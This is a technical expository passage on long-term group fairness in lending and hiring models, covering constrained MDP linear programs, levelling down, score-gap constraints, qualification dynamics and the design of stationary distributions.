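The cost of a parity rule depends heavily on how much the bank loses on a low-score loan. Each such loan gives the bank a 50% chance of gaining a customer who will earn it 1 in every later period. At a discount factor of 1/2, those profits are worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 today, so the chance is worth 0.5. If the loss is 0.2, a far-sighted bank lends to everyone in B even without a parity rule and earns 0.60 on average. A short-sighted bank, which considers only the current loan, refuses B and earns 0.50. The rule would therefore cost the far-sighted bank nothing and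 increase the short-sighted bank's profit.

Patience matters in the same way. With the loss at 0.8, a bank with a discount factor above about 0.62 would lend to group B without being forced to. A regulator who sees a bank refuse group B therefore cannot tell from the refusals alone whether the loans are bad business or the bank is impatient.

Equality of opportunity requires much less of the bank in this setting. Suppose that 20% of B starts with a high score, and that "qualified" means having a high score at the start. The bank already lends to every high scorer in both groups, so it satisfies the constraint without changing its policy and earns 0.60. It never lends to the other 80% of B, although a loan would immediately raise the scores of half of them. Exact demographic parity would include them and reduce the bank's reward to 0.52. Because qualification is fixed at the start, equality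 of opportunity leaves out the people whose prospects depend most on the bank's decisions.

The same numbers can describe hiring. The high scorers are experienced workers, and the low scorers are trainees who cost the employer 0.8 each year until they learn the skill. The calculation applies to hiring only if the employer has a job for everyone it wants to hire.

### Why the Bellman equation is not enough

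Without a fairness constraint, the bank can solve its problem one state at a time. Let V(s) be the highest cumulative reward it can obtain from a person now in state s. The Bellman equation, the standard tool for MDPs, expresses this value through the states one step ahead:

V(s) = max over a of [(1 − γ)R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)]

Here P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. When the loss is 0.8, always refusing a low scorer in group B is worth 0 to the bank and lending is worth −0.20, so the bank refuses. It can work this out without knowing anything about group A.

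A cumulative constraint removes that independence. Whether the bank should lend to a low scorer in B now depends on how many offers A gets and on how large the two groups are. The Bellman equation has no term for either, so solving it for each group separately would return the unconstrained policy.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts David Blackwell's 1965 theorem that an MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a policy without lotteries that is optimal from every starting state. Under a fairness constraint, the best policy may need a lottery and may depend on the distribution of starting states. The best policy at a tolerance of 0.1 uses a lottery with odds of 6/7. If B's share of the population rises from 50% to 90%, the best policy under exact parity switches from lending to everyone to lending to nobody, although each applicant's situation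 is unchanged.

Searching over policies directly is also awkward, because averaging two policies does not generally average their rewards. Lending to B's low scorers with probability 0 gives B a cumulative reward of 0, and with probability 1 gives it 1. Lending with probability 1/2 gives 0.6 rather than 0.5, since some borrowers move up early and keep getting loans. Wen and colleagues identify this kind of non-convexity as the main difficulty. Because of it, a search that improves a policy in small steps can stop at one that no small change would improve, even when a much better one exists.

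### The linear program

The difficulty disappears if the bank chooses how often each thing happens and works out the policy afterwards. The discounted frequency of action a in state s is

x(s,a) = (1 − γ) × [Pr(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ Pr(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …]

These frequencies add up to 1 over all states and actions. Averaging the frequencies under "never lend to B" and "always lend to B" produces the frequencies for lending to low scorers with probability 0.4. That policy gives B a cumulative reward of exactly 0.5.

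**The objective.** The bank's reward in any period depends only on the state and the action, so its cumulative reward is each reward multiplied by its frequency:

maximise Σ_s,a x(s,a) R(s,a)

**The flow equations.** A bank cannot choose frequencies freely, because people have to get into a state before it can decide about them there. A person is in state s′ either because she started there or because she moved there from the state she was in one period earlier. Let D(s′) be the share of people who start in s′. Separating period 0 from the later periods in the definition of x gives, for every state s′,

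Σ_a x(s′,a) = (1 − γ)D(s′) + γ Σ_s,a x(s,a) P(s′|s,a)

The factor γ appears on the right because an arrival comes one period after the decision that caused it.

No frequency can be negative. Wen and colleagues leave this constraint implicit, but without it the bank could raise its calculated profit by making a negative number of bad loans.

**The fairness constraint.** Let g_A and g_B be the groups' population shares. Group A's frequencies add up to g_A, so dividing by g_A turns them into an average per member:

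|(1/g_A) Σ_(s in A),a x(s,a) w(s,a) − (1/g_B) Σ_(s in B),a x(s,a) w(s,a)| ≤ ε

Requiring the absolute value of the gap to be below ε amounts to two linear inequalities, one for each direction of the gap. The whole program is therefore linear in x, and standard software can solve it quickly. The objective and the flow equations are decades old. Wen and colleagues contributed the observation that fairness between groups can also be expressed with linear constraints.

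**The policy.** The bank converts the solution into lending probabilities by dividing:

π(a|s) = x(s,a) / Σ_a′ x(s,a′)

In a state that nobody ever reaches, it can do anything.

For the two-score example, let a₁ and a₀ be the frequencies of offers and refusals in group A, l₁ and l₀ those for B's low scorers, and h₁ and h₀ those for members of B who have reached a high score. With a tolerance of 0.1, the program simplifies to

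maximise a₁ − 0.8l₁ + h₁

subject to

a₁ + a₀ = 1/2

3l₁ + 2l₀ = 1

h₁ + h₀ = l₁/2

−0.1 ≤ 2a₁ − 2(l₁ + h₁) ≤ 0.1

with no variable below zero. The best solution lends to everyone in A, so a₁ = 0.5, and B needs offers totalling 0.45. The cheapest way to supply them is to lend to everybody who moves up, which gives l₁ = 0.30, h₁ = 0.15 and l₀ = 0.05. The objective is 0.5 − 0.24 + 0.15 = 0.41, and the lending probability for low scorers is 0.30/0.35 = 6/7.

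### Why it is exact, and when it applies

The program would be useless if it allowed frequencies that no policy could produce. The proof that it does not has two steps.

Every policy, even one that remembers an applicant's whole history, produces frequencies that satisfy the flow equations, because the derivation of those equations did not depend on how the bank chooses its actions.

Conversely, take any x that satisfies the equations and compute π from it by division. The state totals, y(s) = Σ_a x(s,a), then satisfy

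y(s′) = (1 − γ)D(s′) + γ Σ_s,a y(s) π(a|s) P(s′|s,a)

The discounted state frequencies that π generates satisfy the same equation. This equation has only one solution, because each substitution of the equation into itself multiplies the difference between any two solutions by γ, so the difference must be zero. Therefore π generates both y and x.

Frequencies and policies therefore match one to one, apart from arbitrary choices in states that nobody reaches. Maximising over x gives the best policy, and a bank that already uses the applicant's state gains nothing by also using her earlier history. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the set of possible frequencies as a convex polytope, a many-sided solid with flat faces. The fairness constraint makes two flat cuts through this solid. Wen and colleagues prove that their algorithm returns an optimal fair policy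 if and only if some fair policy exists.

The result requires finitely many states. The loan model has infinitely many, because α and β can grow without limit, so a bank would have to cap the length of the record or round it. Group membership must also be fixed, since the fairness constraint is correct only if everyone now in a state labelled A also started in A. Wen and colleagues consider race and gender to meet this condition and doubt that fairness constraints make sense for attributes that change. That seems too pessimistic for marital status or age. A bank could add each person's group at first application to the state. This label would never change, so the program would work as before. But it would then equalize rewards between people who started in different groups, which may not be the equality that anyone wants.

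The bank must also know the transition probabilities, including how refusals affect applicants, and the bank and applicants must share a discount factor. With different factors, the same policy would have one set of frequencies for the bank and another for the applicants, so a single x could not represent both.

For problems outside these limits, Wen and colleagues offer a search method that needs neither finite states nor fixed groups. It generates many candidate policies at random and simulates applicants under each one to estimate the bank's reward and the gap between groups. It then generates new policies near the candidates with the smallest gaps, or near the most profitable ones once enough candidates are fair. Given enough simulated histories, the policy it returns is very likely to be fair. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of histories required. The policy may be far from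 the most profitable fair one, because the guarantee covers only fairness.

### The multiplier as a subsidy

Every constraint in a linear program has a multiplier, which is the rate at which the objective improves as the constraint is loosened. In the two-score example, raising the tolerance from 0 to 0.1 increases the bank's reward from 0.40 to 0.41, so the multiplier μ is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1.

This number also works as a set of prices. The multiplier in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) enters the problem as an addition to the reward. Applied to the fairness constraint, that addition changes the bank's reward to

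- for members of B: R(s,a) + (μ/g_B) w(s,a)
- for members of A: R(s,a) − (μ/g_A) w(s,a)

With two groups of equal size, every loan to B carries a subsidy of 0.2 and every loan to A a tax of 0.2. A low-score loan in B now costs the bank 0.6 instead of 0.8, and a high-score loan there earns 1.2 instead of 1. Lending to everyone in B yields 2/3 × (−0.6) + 1/3 × 1.2 = 0, so the bank breaks even on the group. It still earns 0.8 on each loan to A, so it continues to lend there.

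The subsidy makes the constraint part of the reward, so the Bellman equation applies again. At this subsidy, however, the bank is indifferent between lending to low scorers in B and refusing them, so any lending probability satisfies the equation. Only the constraint determines that the probability must be 6/7. A government that paid banks this subsidy without a rule on outcomes could therefore get no lending to B or a great deal. It would have to pay slightly more than 0.2 to be sure of the loans.

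The subsidy also measures how far the bank's interests are from the group's. It is zero whenever the bank would treat the groups equally without being required to, as in the example with a loss of 0.2.

### Levelling down

The program minimises what equality costs the bank, and sometimes the cheapest way to make two groups equal is to reduce the better-off group's reward. Let g be B's share of the population. Lending to everyone earns the bank 1 − g from A and loses it 0.2g on B, for a total of 1 − 1.2g, which is positive only when g is below 5/6.

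| B's share of the population | Bank's reward, no constraint | Bank's reward if it lends to everyone | Choice under exact parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | Lend to everyone |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.16 | Lend to everyone |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 | Lend to everyone |
| 90% | 0.10 | −0.08 | Lend to nobody |

In the last row, the gap between the groups is zero, but A's members lose loans they would have repaid and B's members gain nothing. In Liu and colleagues' one-round model, a bank facing a large disadvantaged group also prefers to cut lending to the other group, though the effect is milder.

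Allowing some gap between the groups' rewards changes little. With B at 90% and a tolerance of 0.1, the bank still refuses all of B and lends to A one time in ten, which earns it 0.01. The constraint's implied tax on loans to A has risen to 1 and takes the whole profit, while its subsidy for B is only about 0.11, too small to make lending to B worthwhile. The program can also handle a one-sided constraint that only forbids A from receiving more than B, but this does not help either, because the bank can still satisfy it by cutting loans to A.

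Levelling down happens here because lending to group B loses money even in the long run. If the bank's discount factor were above 0.62, lending to everyone would be its most profitable policy at any group size. The risk of levelling down is greatest when the disadvantaged group is large and the institution either has a low discount factor or loses a lot on each loan.

### When only a lottery is fair, and when nothing is

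A lottery treats people with identical records differently by chance, which some applicants will find hard to accept. With two groups and two actions, though, some optimal fair policy uses a lottery in at most one state, as the bank does for B's low scorers. An optimal solution to a linear program never needs more non-zero variables than there are binding constraints, which here are one flow equation per state and one side of the fairness constraint. Each state that people reach needs at least one non-zero variable for its action, so at most one state needs two.

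In the two-score example, the lottery is the most profitable fair policy but not the only one, since lending to everyone is also fair. Wen and colleagues prove that an optimal fair policy may have to be random, and that in some problems no fair policy exists. Two invented cases show how each can happen.

Suppose members of A can borrow from a credit union, which is worth 0.5 to them in every period whatever the bank does. Members of B can borrow only from the bank, and a loan is worth 1 to them. Scores never change. The gap is 0.5 in B's favour if the bank always lends to B, and 0.5 in A's favour if it never does. Exact parity requires lending to each member of B half the time, and if the tolerated gap is below 0.5, every fair policy is randomized.

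The two-score example has no fair policy if the tolerance is below 2/3 and the individual reward is 1 in each period in which a person has a high score, whether or not she gets a loan. Members of A then receive a cumulative reward of 1. Members of B start low, and even if the bank lends to them every time, they spend only a third of their discounted time at a high score, so the gap is at least 2/3. The bank cannot close it by refusing loans to A, because refusal does not lower anyone's score.

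Wen and colleagues also show that a fair policy always exists if the individual reward depends only on the action, not the state. Any policy that ignores the state, such as lending to everyone with probability 0.3, then gives all groups the same average reward. The same argument covers equality of opportunity, because such a policy treats qualified people the same regardless of group.

An individual reward of 1 for each offer satisfies the condition, but rewards based on wealth or credit scores do not. Equality may therefore be impossible for the individual rewards that most closely reflect people's welfare. The guarantee is also weak, because the policies that ignore the state include lending to nobody.

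### Group membership in the optimal policy

In the two-score example, the bank can apply its fair policy without knowing who belongs to which group, because the groups have no scores in common, which is unusual. In a modified example, the groups are again equal in size, but 20% of A and all of B start with a low score.

| Policy | Low scorer in A | Low scorer in B | Cumulative reward in each group | Bank's average reward |
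|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | Refused | Refused | A 0.8, B 0 | 0.40 |
| Best policy with exact parity | Refused | Loan with probability 8/11 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Best group-blind policy with exact parity | Loan | Loan | 1 | 0.28 |

The optimal fair policy treats two people with the same score differently because of their group, since lending to A's low scorers would lose money and widen the gap that the bank is paying to close. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) makes this difference explicit by defining the solution as a pair of policies, one for each group. The refused fifth of A never gets a loan, which the group average does not show.

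Ignoring group membership lowers this bank's profit by another 0.04, but it is better for applicants, because the most profitable group-blind way to equalise the groups is to lend to everyone. If the population had more low scorers, a group-blind bank could instead choose to lend to nobody.

A ban on using group membership also breaks the linear program. The bank would have to lend with the same probability to members of A and B who are otherwise in the same state:

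x((A,s), offer) / Σ_a x((A,s),a) = x((B,s), offer) / Σ_a x((B,s),a)

Clearing the fractions produces products of unknowns, so the condition is not linear and an optimal solution is no longer guaranteed. Chi and colleagues work within such a restriction. They train one policy for both groups and encourage it to treat them in ways that lead them through similar states.

Credit law makes the restriction matter in practice. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination by race or sex, among other grounds. One exception was the special purpose credit programme, which a lender could design for a disadvantaged group. A rule issued in April 2026 bars race, colour, national origin and sex as criteria for such programmes, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's page on the regulation that implements the act, *12 CFR Part 1002*. The ban applies to for-profit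 lenders and leaves government and non-profit programmes unchanged (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, 2026). The same rule removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral practice with unequal and unjustified effects. A for-profit bank therefore may not use the group-specific policy for racial groups, and it is no longer liable under the regulation for the gap that a neutral policy leaves. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the briefing in a lawsuit against it to last until January 2027. In the European Union, member states have had to apply a new consumer credit directive since 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *Published in OJ CCD II*, 2023). *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 6* (European Union, 2023) prohibits credit conditions that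 discriminate by nationality, residence or any ground in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include sex and race. It permits different conditions that are "duly justified by objective criteria", but does not specify whether closing a gap between groups is such a criterion.

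## Equalising applicants' later condition

A bank can offer two groups the same number of loans and still leave one much worse off than the other. The group that starts with less wealth may gain less from each loan, and the group with lower scores may default more often. Some researchers therefore judge a policy by people's later scores, skills, wealth or qualifications, and treat loans and jobs as ways to improve them.

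Palit and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulated lending market. When they penalised the lender for any gap between men's and women's average wealth, the final gap was about 47 units, compared with 1,087 under equality of opportunity. The penalised lender kept about two thirds of the maximum profit, and almost everyone got a loan at some point, whereas between 15% and 26% of each group never got one under equality of opportunity. The penalty stayed in force throughout because the gap kept reopening.

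The result depends on how the lender learns, as well as on the simulator's costless defaults. When Palit and colleagues applied the same wealth penalty to a lender trained without accounting for its effect on who applies, the average gap was 745 and women's wealth grew about five times as fast as men's.

Equalising applicants' later condition can mean equalising its level or its improvement. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, require both groups' qualifications to grow by the same amount on average. If one group starts at a score of 600 and the other at 480, gains of 20 points each satisfy this rule but leave the gap at 120. A stricter rule would limit the gap itself. Lear and Zhang split any difference in growth into the immediate effect of decisions, their delayed effect through later states, and the part that would arise even if the institution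 accepted nobody.

### A limit on the gap in average scores

Jabbari and Wang take the lending model of Liu and colleagues and add a limit on the gap between the groups' average scores after the bank has made its decisions. If μ_A and μ_B are the averages beforehand and Δμ_A and Δμ_B are the average changes that the bank's loans cause, the limit is

|(μ_A + Δμ_A) − (μ_B + Δμ_B)| ≤ ε

Group A is now the better-off group. The rule does not restrict how many loans each group gets. Jabbari and Wang describe the rule as a form of restorative justice because they expect it to make the bank invest in the group with the lower average.

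They sort applicants by a loan's average effect on the bank's profit and on the borrower's score. The last column uses the earlier loan values, under which the bank breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.80 and the borrower at two thirds.

| Category | Bank's profit | Borrower's score | Repayment probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable and improving | Gain | Rises | 0.80 or more |
| Investment candidates | Loss | Rises | Two thirds to 0.80 |
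| Extractive candidates | Gain | Falls | None |
| Unprofitable and degrading | Loss | Falls | Below two thirds |

A bank that maximises one round's profit lends only to applicants who are profitable and improving. A limit on the gap between the groups' averages might change the outcome for investment candidates, since lending to those in group B raises B's average at a cost to the bank.

The bank can also comply by lending less to group A, which is often cheaper and is again levelling down, this time of scores. With the same loan values, refusing a borrower in A who repays with probability 0.9 costs the bank 0.5 and removes 52.5 points of improvement. Lending to an investment candidate in B who repays with probability 0.7 also costs 0.5 but adds only 7.5 points. If the groups are equally large, narrowing the gap by refusing borrowers in A therefore costs one seventh as much per point. A bank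 that considers only one round will refuse good borrowers in A before it invests in B, unless A is more than seven times as large as B.

Jabbari and Wang prove that the best policy under the limit uses a threshold in each group, and that the two thresholds may differ. They reason that stronger borrowers bring more profit per point of improvement, so a bank that can only raise scores in group A by a limited total lends to the strongest applicants there. This is correct if the bank never makes loans that lower scores on average, but there are exceptions without this restriction.

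Suppose members of groups A and B either have a score of 800 and repay with probability 0.9, or have a score of 400 and repay with probability 0.2. Half of A and a fifth of B have the high score, so the averages are 600 and 480, and the rule allows a gap of at most 100. Lending to every high scorer in B raises its average to 490.5. If the bank refuses everyone in A, the gap is still 109.5, so the bank has to lower A's average to comply. The cheapest way is to refuse A's high scorers and lend to about 18% of its low scorers, who lose 105 points each on average. If A is a fifth of the population, the bank still makes a profit overall, while any compliant policy with a score threshold in A would lose money. Jabbari and Wang exclude deliberately harmful loans in their later results, and a regulator who limited the gap would need to do the same.

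### The price in one round

The price of fairness is the share of its best attainable profit that the bank loses by meeting the constraint. Jabbari and Wang define it for the worst case over all possible populations and show that in one round it can come arbitrarily close to 1.

Their example has two groups, A and B, of equal size and with almost the same scores. Everyone in A is certain to repay, and everyone in B repays with the probability at which the bank breaks even. A repayment adds one point to the borrower's score and a default removes one. If a default costs the bank only slightly more than a repayment earns, B's members repay about half the time, so loans hardly change their average score, while each loan to A adds a point. With a tolerance of 0.05 points for the gap between the groups, the bank can lend to only about 5% of A and loses about 95% of its profit.

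This requires the probability of repayment to jump from one half to one between neighbouring scores. Jabbari and Wang prove that the price can approach 1 even when the two groups' score distributions are nearly identical. In their construction, nearly everyone in both groups, say 99%, is in the degrading category and gets no loans. The remaining 1% always repay in A and repay half the time in B. The bank's whole profit comes from A's 1%, and lending to them raises A's average by 0.01 points. Exact equality therefore forbids all profitable lending.

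The tolerance matters more than the theorem's wording suggests. If the starting gap is negligible, a tolerance of 0.001 points lets the bank lend to a tenth of A's good borrowers, and with a tolerance of 0.01 the bank loses nothing. The bank's loss is large only when the tolerance is small compared with the difference between the groups, so for nearly identical groups the tolerance must be very small for the loss to be large. The theorem shows that the loss can be large even when the groups are similar, but not that a large loss is likely.

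Jabbari and Wang also give conditions under which the price is lower. Roughly, group B must have enough profitable borrowers, and lending to them, and perhaps to some investment candidates, must bring the gap within the tolerance. The guarantee is weak, because even in the best case it ensures the bank only an eighth of its unconstrained profit.

### Investing over many rounds

Jabbari and Wang's investment policy is to lend to everyone in both groups whose score a loan is expected to raise, whether or not the loan makes money. The bank can recover its early losses over many rounds, because more applicants become good customers and those who reach the top of the scale keep earning it the maximum profit. The fraction of profit it gives up therefore shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

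They simulated this with one million people, 70% of them in group A, over 100 rounds. Scores ran from 0 to 100 and averaged 90 in A and 70 in B, and the probability of repaying rose in a straight line from 0 at the bottom score to 1 at the top. They compared four policies:

- a short-sighted policy that maximises each round's profit
- the investment policy
- a threshold policy that maximises profit while keeping the expected gap within 0.01
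- a linear program that forces the expected gap to zero in every round

The investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more than each of the other three policies. This is better evidence for the idea than the theorems, because the simulated borrowers fail far more often than the theorems' assumptions allow.

The loan values in the paper's appendix need correcting before anyone can check the result. A repayment gives the bank +2 and the borrower +2 points, while a default gives the bank −2 and the borrower −14 points. With those numbers, loans lower the score, on average, of anyone who repays with probability below 0.875, so the investment policy would refuse nearly all of group B and the gap could not close. The −2 and −14 appear to be swapped. If they are, the bank breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.875 and the borrower at 0.5, which satisfies the paper's assumption that the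 bank is the stricter party.

With the swapped values, a first loan to an average member of B loses the bank 2.8 and raises her score by 0.8. On the average path, she becomes profitable after about 16 rounds and reaches the top score after about 23. Over 100 rounds the bank earns about 130 from her, but the simulation counts profit in round 100 as fully as profit in round 1. At a discount factor of 0.95, which is ordinary if a round is a year, the early losses outweigh the later profits by about 6 in present value. The bank needs a discount factor of about 0.96 or more to invest willingly. As in the previous section's two-score example, the price of fairness vanishes for a very patient bank.

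Hardly anyone in the simulation is in the degrading category either. Only a few dozen of the 300,000 members of group B start with scores below 50, so nearly everyone in both groups can reach the top.

### What the many-round theorems assume

Jabbari and Wang prove two theorems about investment. In one, the score changes after every loan, and the bank lends only to people who have never failed. They prove that the gap shrinks and that the price of fairness approaches a small number, roughly proportional to the failure rate, as the number of rounds grows. The theorem assumes that failure is very rare among all applicants whose scores a loan would raise. Their failure rate can be at most the better-off group's initial advantage, as a fraction of the top score, divided by a "sufficiently large" constant.

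If the advantage is a quarter of the scale and the constant is 50, the limit on the chance of default is 0.5%. The proof's bounds would need a constant of about 2,400. Even at 0.5%, a loan loses money only if a default costs the bank more than 199 times what a repayment earns. Liu and colleagues' experiment used ratios of 4 and 10, at which every one of these applicants is already profitable. The theorem therefore covers hardly any of the investment cases that motivate it. It also leaves out anyone who would benefit from a loan but has, say, a 10% chance of default.

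The theorem has another gap, concerning how many people in each group are worth lending to. Suppose worthwhile applicants start with a score of 90 and everyone else has 20. The policy raises the worthwhile applicants to 100 and never lends to the others.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of worthwhile applicants | 80% | 50% | |
| Average score before | 76 | 55 | 21 |
| Average score after | 84 | 60 | 24 |

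The investment policy widens the gap, although according to the theorem the gap should narrow. The proof leaves out what the worthwhile applicants add to each group's average once they reach the top score. These contributions cancel only if both groups have the same share of worthwhile applicants, so the theorem needs equal shares as an extra assumption. In practice, the disadvantaged group will often have the smaller share.

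The other theorem allows more frequent failure but requires the bank to make many loans to each person before it updates her score, so that good and bad luck average out. The number of loans must be at least

5 × (points for a repayment + points lost in a default) × log T

where T is the number of rounds and the logarithm is natural. With two points either way and 100 rounds, that is 93 loans before each update. The theorem also assumes that the expected score change is a positive whole number at every score. With two points either way, this allows only repayment probabilities of 0.75 and 1. Read literally, the assumption leaves nobody in the degrading category, and equality follows because everyone climbs to the top.

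The investment policy never lends to people in the degrading category, who make up 60% of the five-tier group used earlier. Refusing a loan does not change an applicant's score in this model, so their scores never change. Lending therefore cannot close a gap that consists mainly of such people, however patient the bank is.

### When qualifications change and scores do not

In the models so far, a loan moves a person along the score scale, and each score always corresponds to the same probability of repaying. In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020), decisions instead change whether a person is qualified. The institution sees only a score, not whether the person is qualified. The distribution of scores among qualified people never changes, and neither does the distribution among unqualified people.

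The same score then implies a different probability of being qualified in each group. If a score is three times as common among qualified people as among unqualified ones, someone with that score has a 0.75 probability of being qualified in a group where half the members are qualified, but only 0.43 in a group where a fifth are. An institution that knows this will set a higher threshold for the second group, even if it has no other reason to treat the groups differently.

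Let q be the share of a group that is qualified. The institution accepts a fraction a₁ of qualified people and a fraction a₀ of unqualified ones. T₁₁ and T₁₀ are the probabilities that a qualified person is still qualified in the next round after an acceptance and after a rejection. T₀₁ and T₀₀ are the probabilities that an unqualified person becomes qualified after each. The next round's share is

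q′ = q × [a₁T₁₁ + (1 − a₁)T₁₀] + (1 − q) × [a₀T₀₁ + (1 − a₀)T₀₀]

An equilibrium is a qualified share that stays the same from one round to the next. Suppose an employer accepts 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified, and T₁₁ = 0.9, T₁₀ = 0.7, T₀₁ = 0.5 and T₀₀ = 0.2. Each round, 86% of the qualified remain so and 26% of the unqualified become qualified, so the share settles at 0.26/(0.26 + 0.14) = 65%. Zhang and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists if the thresholds respond continuously to the qualified shares, and that there is only one if decisions affect later qualification weakly enough.

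In this example, acceptance makes people more likely to be qualified later, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect. The reverse is "lack of motivation", where accepted people stop making an effort and become less likely to be qualified. If the groups have the same score distributions but different transition probabilities, imposing demographic parity or equality of opportunity in every round narrows the long-run gap in qualifications when the leg-up effect dominates, and widens it when lack of motivation does. The disadvantaged group does not overtake the other in either case. If the transitions are the same and only the unqualified members' scores differ, equality of opportunity narrows the gap under the leg-up effect, provided that accepting a qualified person is profitable enough. Demographic parity may narrow the gap or reverse it. If the groups would have become equal without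 a rule, either rule can make them unequal whenever their score distributions differ.

In the same model, the institution can push the long-run share of qualified people in a group to its highest or lowest value by accepting everyone or nobody. Zhang and colleagues prove that thresholds can bring two groups to the same share if and only if the ranges between these values overlap. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

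| | T₁₁, T₁₀ | T₀₁, T₀₀ | Long-run share if it rejects everyone | Long-run share if it accepts everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.2 | 40% | 83% |
| Group B | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.15, 0.1 | 17% | 33% |
| Group B, with training for unqualified recruits | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.1 | 17% | 50% |

Without training, no hiring policy gives the two groups equal shares of qualified members. With training, a policy can equalise the shares at any level between 40% and 50%. But if 65% of A are qualified now, reaching that range requires rejecting enough of A's members that some lose their skills. Raising any of the transition probabilities raises a group's long-run qualified share, so more training in B can narrow the gap without harming A.

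Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations that started from real data, using transition probabilities they chose themselves. With FICO scores and a leg-up effect, demographic parity generally led to more equal repayment rates between Black and white borrowers than equality of opportunity did. With COMPAS, a US dataset on reoffending, there was no final condition to equalise in 29% of the settings in which selection lowers the later rate. In those settings the rate kept swinging up and down, because a high rate leads to many selections, which lower the rate, which leads to few selections.

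### Parity at the point of entry

Past hiring can cause differences in transition probabilities, and a temporary rule may then be enough to remove them. *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) models this with two labour markets. Workers first decide how much to invest in education, then enter a temporary market where firms must hire the same share of each group. They later move to a permanent market, where firms hire freely based on individual track records.

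The groups have the same distribution of ability, but education costs more for members of the group with the worse reputation. A group's reputation is the share of its members who have recently done good work in skilled jobs. Members of a group with a poor reputation invest less in education, so fewer of them get skilled jobs, and the group's reputation stays poor. Applying one standard to everyone does not help, because people for whom education is more expensive need more ability to meet it.

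Parity at entry forces firms to set a lower education threshold for the disadvantaged group, so that they hire the same top share of each group by ability. Hu and Chen prove that the groups' reputations then converge to a single value from any starting point. This happens because a gap in qualifications produces a smaller gap in good work, as some unqualified workers compensate with high effort and some qualified workers do not make high effort. Suppose high effort gives a 90% chance of a good result, and without it a qualified worker has a 60% chance and an unqualified one 30%. If 40% of qualified and 60% of unqualified workers do not make high effort, their success rates are 78% and 54%. A gap of 20 percentage points in the share qualified then becomes a gap of 4.8 points in good work. That smaller gap feeds into the next generation's education costs, and the cycle repeats. Once reputations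 are equal, firms hire equal shares without being required to.

The proof also requires that a gap in reputation between the groups cause an equal or smaller gap in qualifications among the next entrants, which Hu and Chen assert without deriving. In the example, the groups would still converge if this step enlarged the gap up to fourfold, but not if education costs depended on reputation steeply enough to enlarge it further.

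Hu and Chen also compare the equal outcome with the outcome when firms are left alone. If firms want more skilled workers than they can find at the highest wage they will pay, the equal outcome leaves some members of the disadvantaged group better off and nobody worse off. This is because the workers from the favoured group who lose a place in the temporary market would not have got skilled jobs in the permanent one. If demand for skilled workers is limited, one group's gains can come at the expense of the other's. They add that hiring may not be fair by any standard before equality is reached.

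Hu and Chen's result differs from the table above because they attribute every difference between the groups to reputation, which parity can repair. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the groups' transition probabilities stay different whatever the institution does. Whether a temporary hiring rule can work depends on which model is closer to the truth, and finding out requires data on how people respond to being hired or rejected.

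Even full equality between groups may not last. In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2025) study two identical groups competing for scarce places, for example at college. In every generation, the college admits the same share of equally qualified people from each group. Chance still opens gaps between the groups, especially in small populations. These gaps close over time, but more slowly the more college matters. If members of whichever group is ahead get even a slight advantage, for instance through better networks, a gap that opened by chance becomes permanent. On this account, an employer that dropped a parity rule once the groups were equal would have to keep watching for new gaps.

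### Choosing the long-run distribution

An institution can choose the long-run outcome first and then look for a policy that produces it, instead of imposing a rule and seeing where it leads. Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, do this for lending. They look for a fixed policy with a stationary distribution that meets a chosen standard of fairness. A stationary distribution here is a spread of scores that the policy reproduces from one round to the next.

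Suppose a loan raises a low scorer to a high score with probability 0.5, and a high scorer falls back with probability 0.1 in each round. If the bank lends to a fifth of low scorers in each round, 10% of low scorers rise and 10% of high scorers fall, so over time the share of high scorers settles at half, whatever it was at the start. If everyone in one group starts high and everyone in the other starts low, the gap between the groups' shares of high scorers shrinks by a fifth in each round and is about 11 percentage points after ten rounds.

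A policy guarantees this convergence if people can eventually get from any score to any other and the population does not move through the scores in a fixed cycle. If a bank never lends to low scorers, its policy fails the first condition because they cannot raise their scores. Rateike and colleagues add both conditions to the bank's optimisation problem. The linear program for equal cumulative rewards can also handle some of these targets. When the discount factor is 1, its flow equations no longer depend on the starting distribution, and a limit on the gap in average scores is still linear.

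Once scores converge, two groups with the same transition probabilities and the same policy have the same distribution of scores, however unequal they were at the start. A bank that wants equal scores therefore needs to treat groups differently only if their transition probabilities differ or convergence would take too long.

Rateike and colleagues tested the method on FICO scores sorted into four bands, with assumed score changes. Their policy, which maximised profit under long-run equality of opportunity, reached the same distribution from ten random starting points and earned only slightly less than a short-sighted profit-maximiser. A second policy maximised the population's ability to repay, subject to the lender breaking even in the long run. When only approvals changed scores, this second policy was fairer in its approvals than the first for about 40 rounds and then became highly unfair.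 If people apply once a year, 40 rounds is most of a working life, so many borrowers would experience only the early, fairer phase.

The method requires the transition probabilities to be known and to stay constant while the population converges. Sometimes no policy can meet the target. Rateike and colleagues point out that varying the policy over time would not help, because any approach must eventually keep the population in the fair state from one round to the next. In those cases, lenders would have to choose a different target, or governments and employers would have to change the transitions, for example through training.

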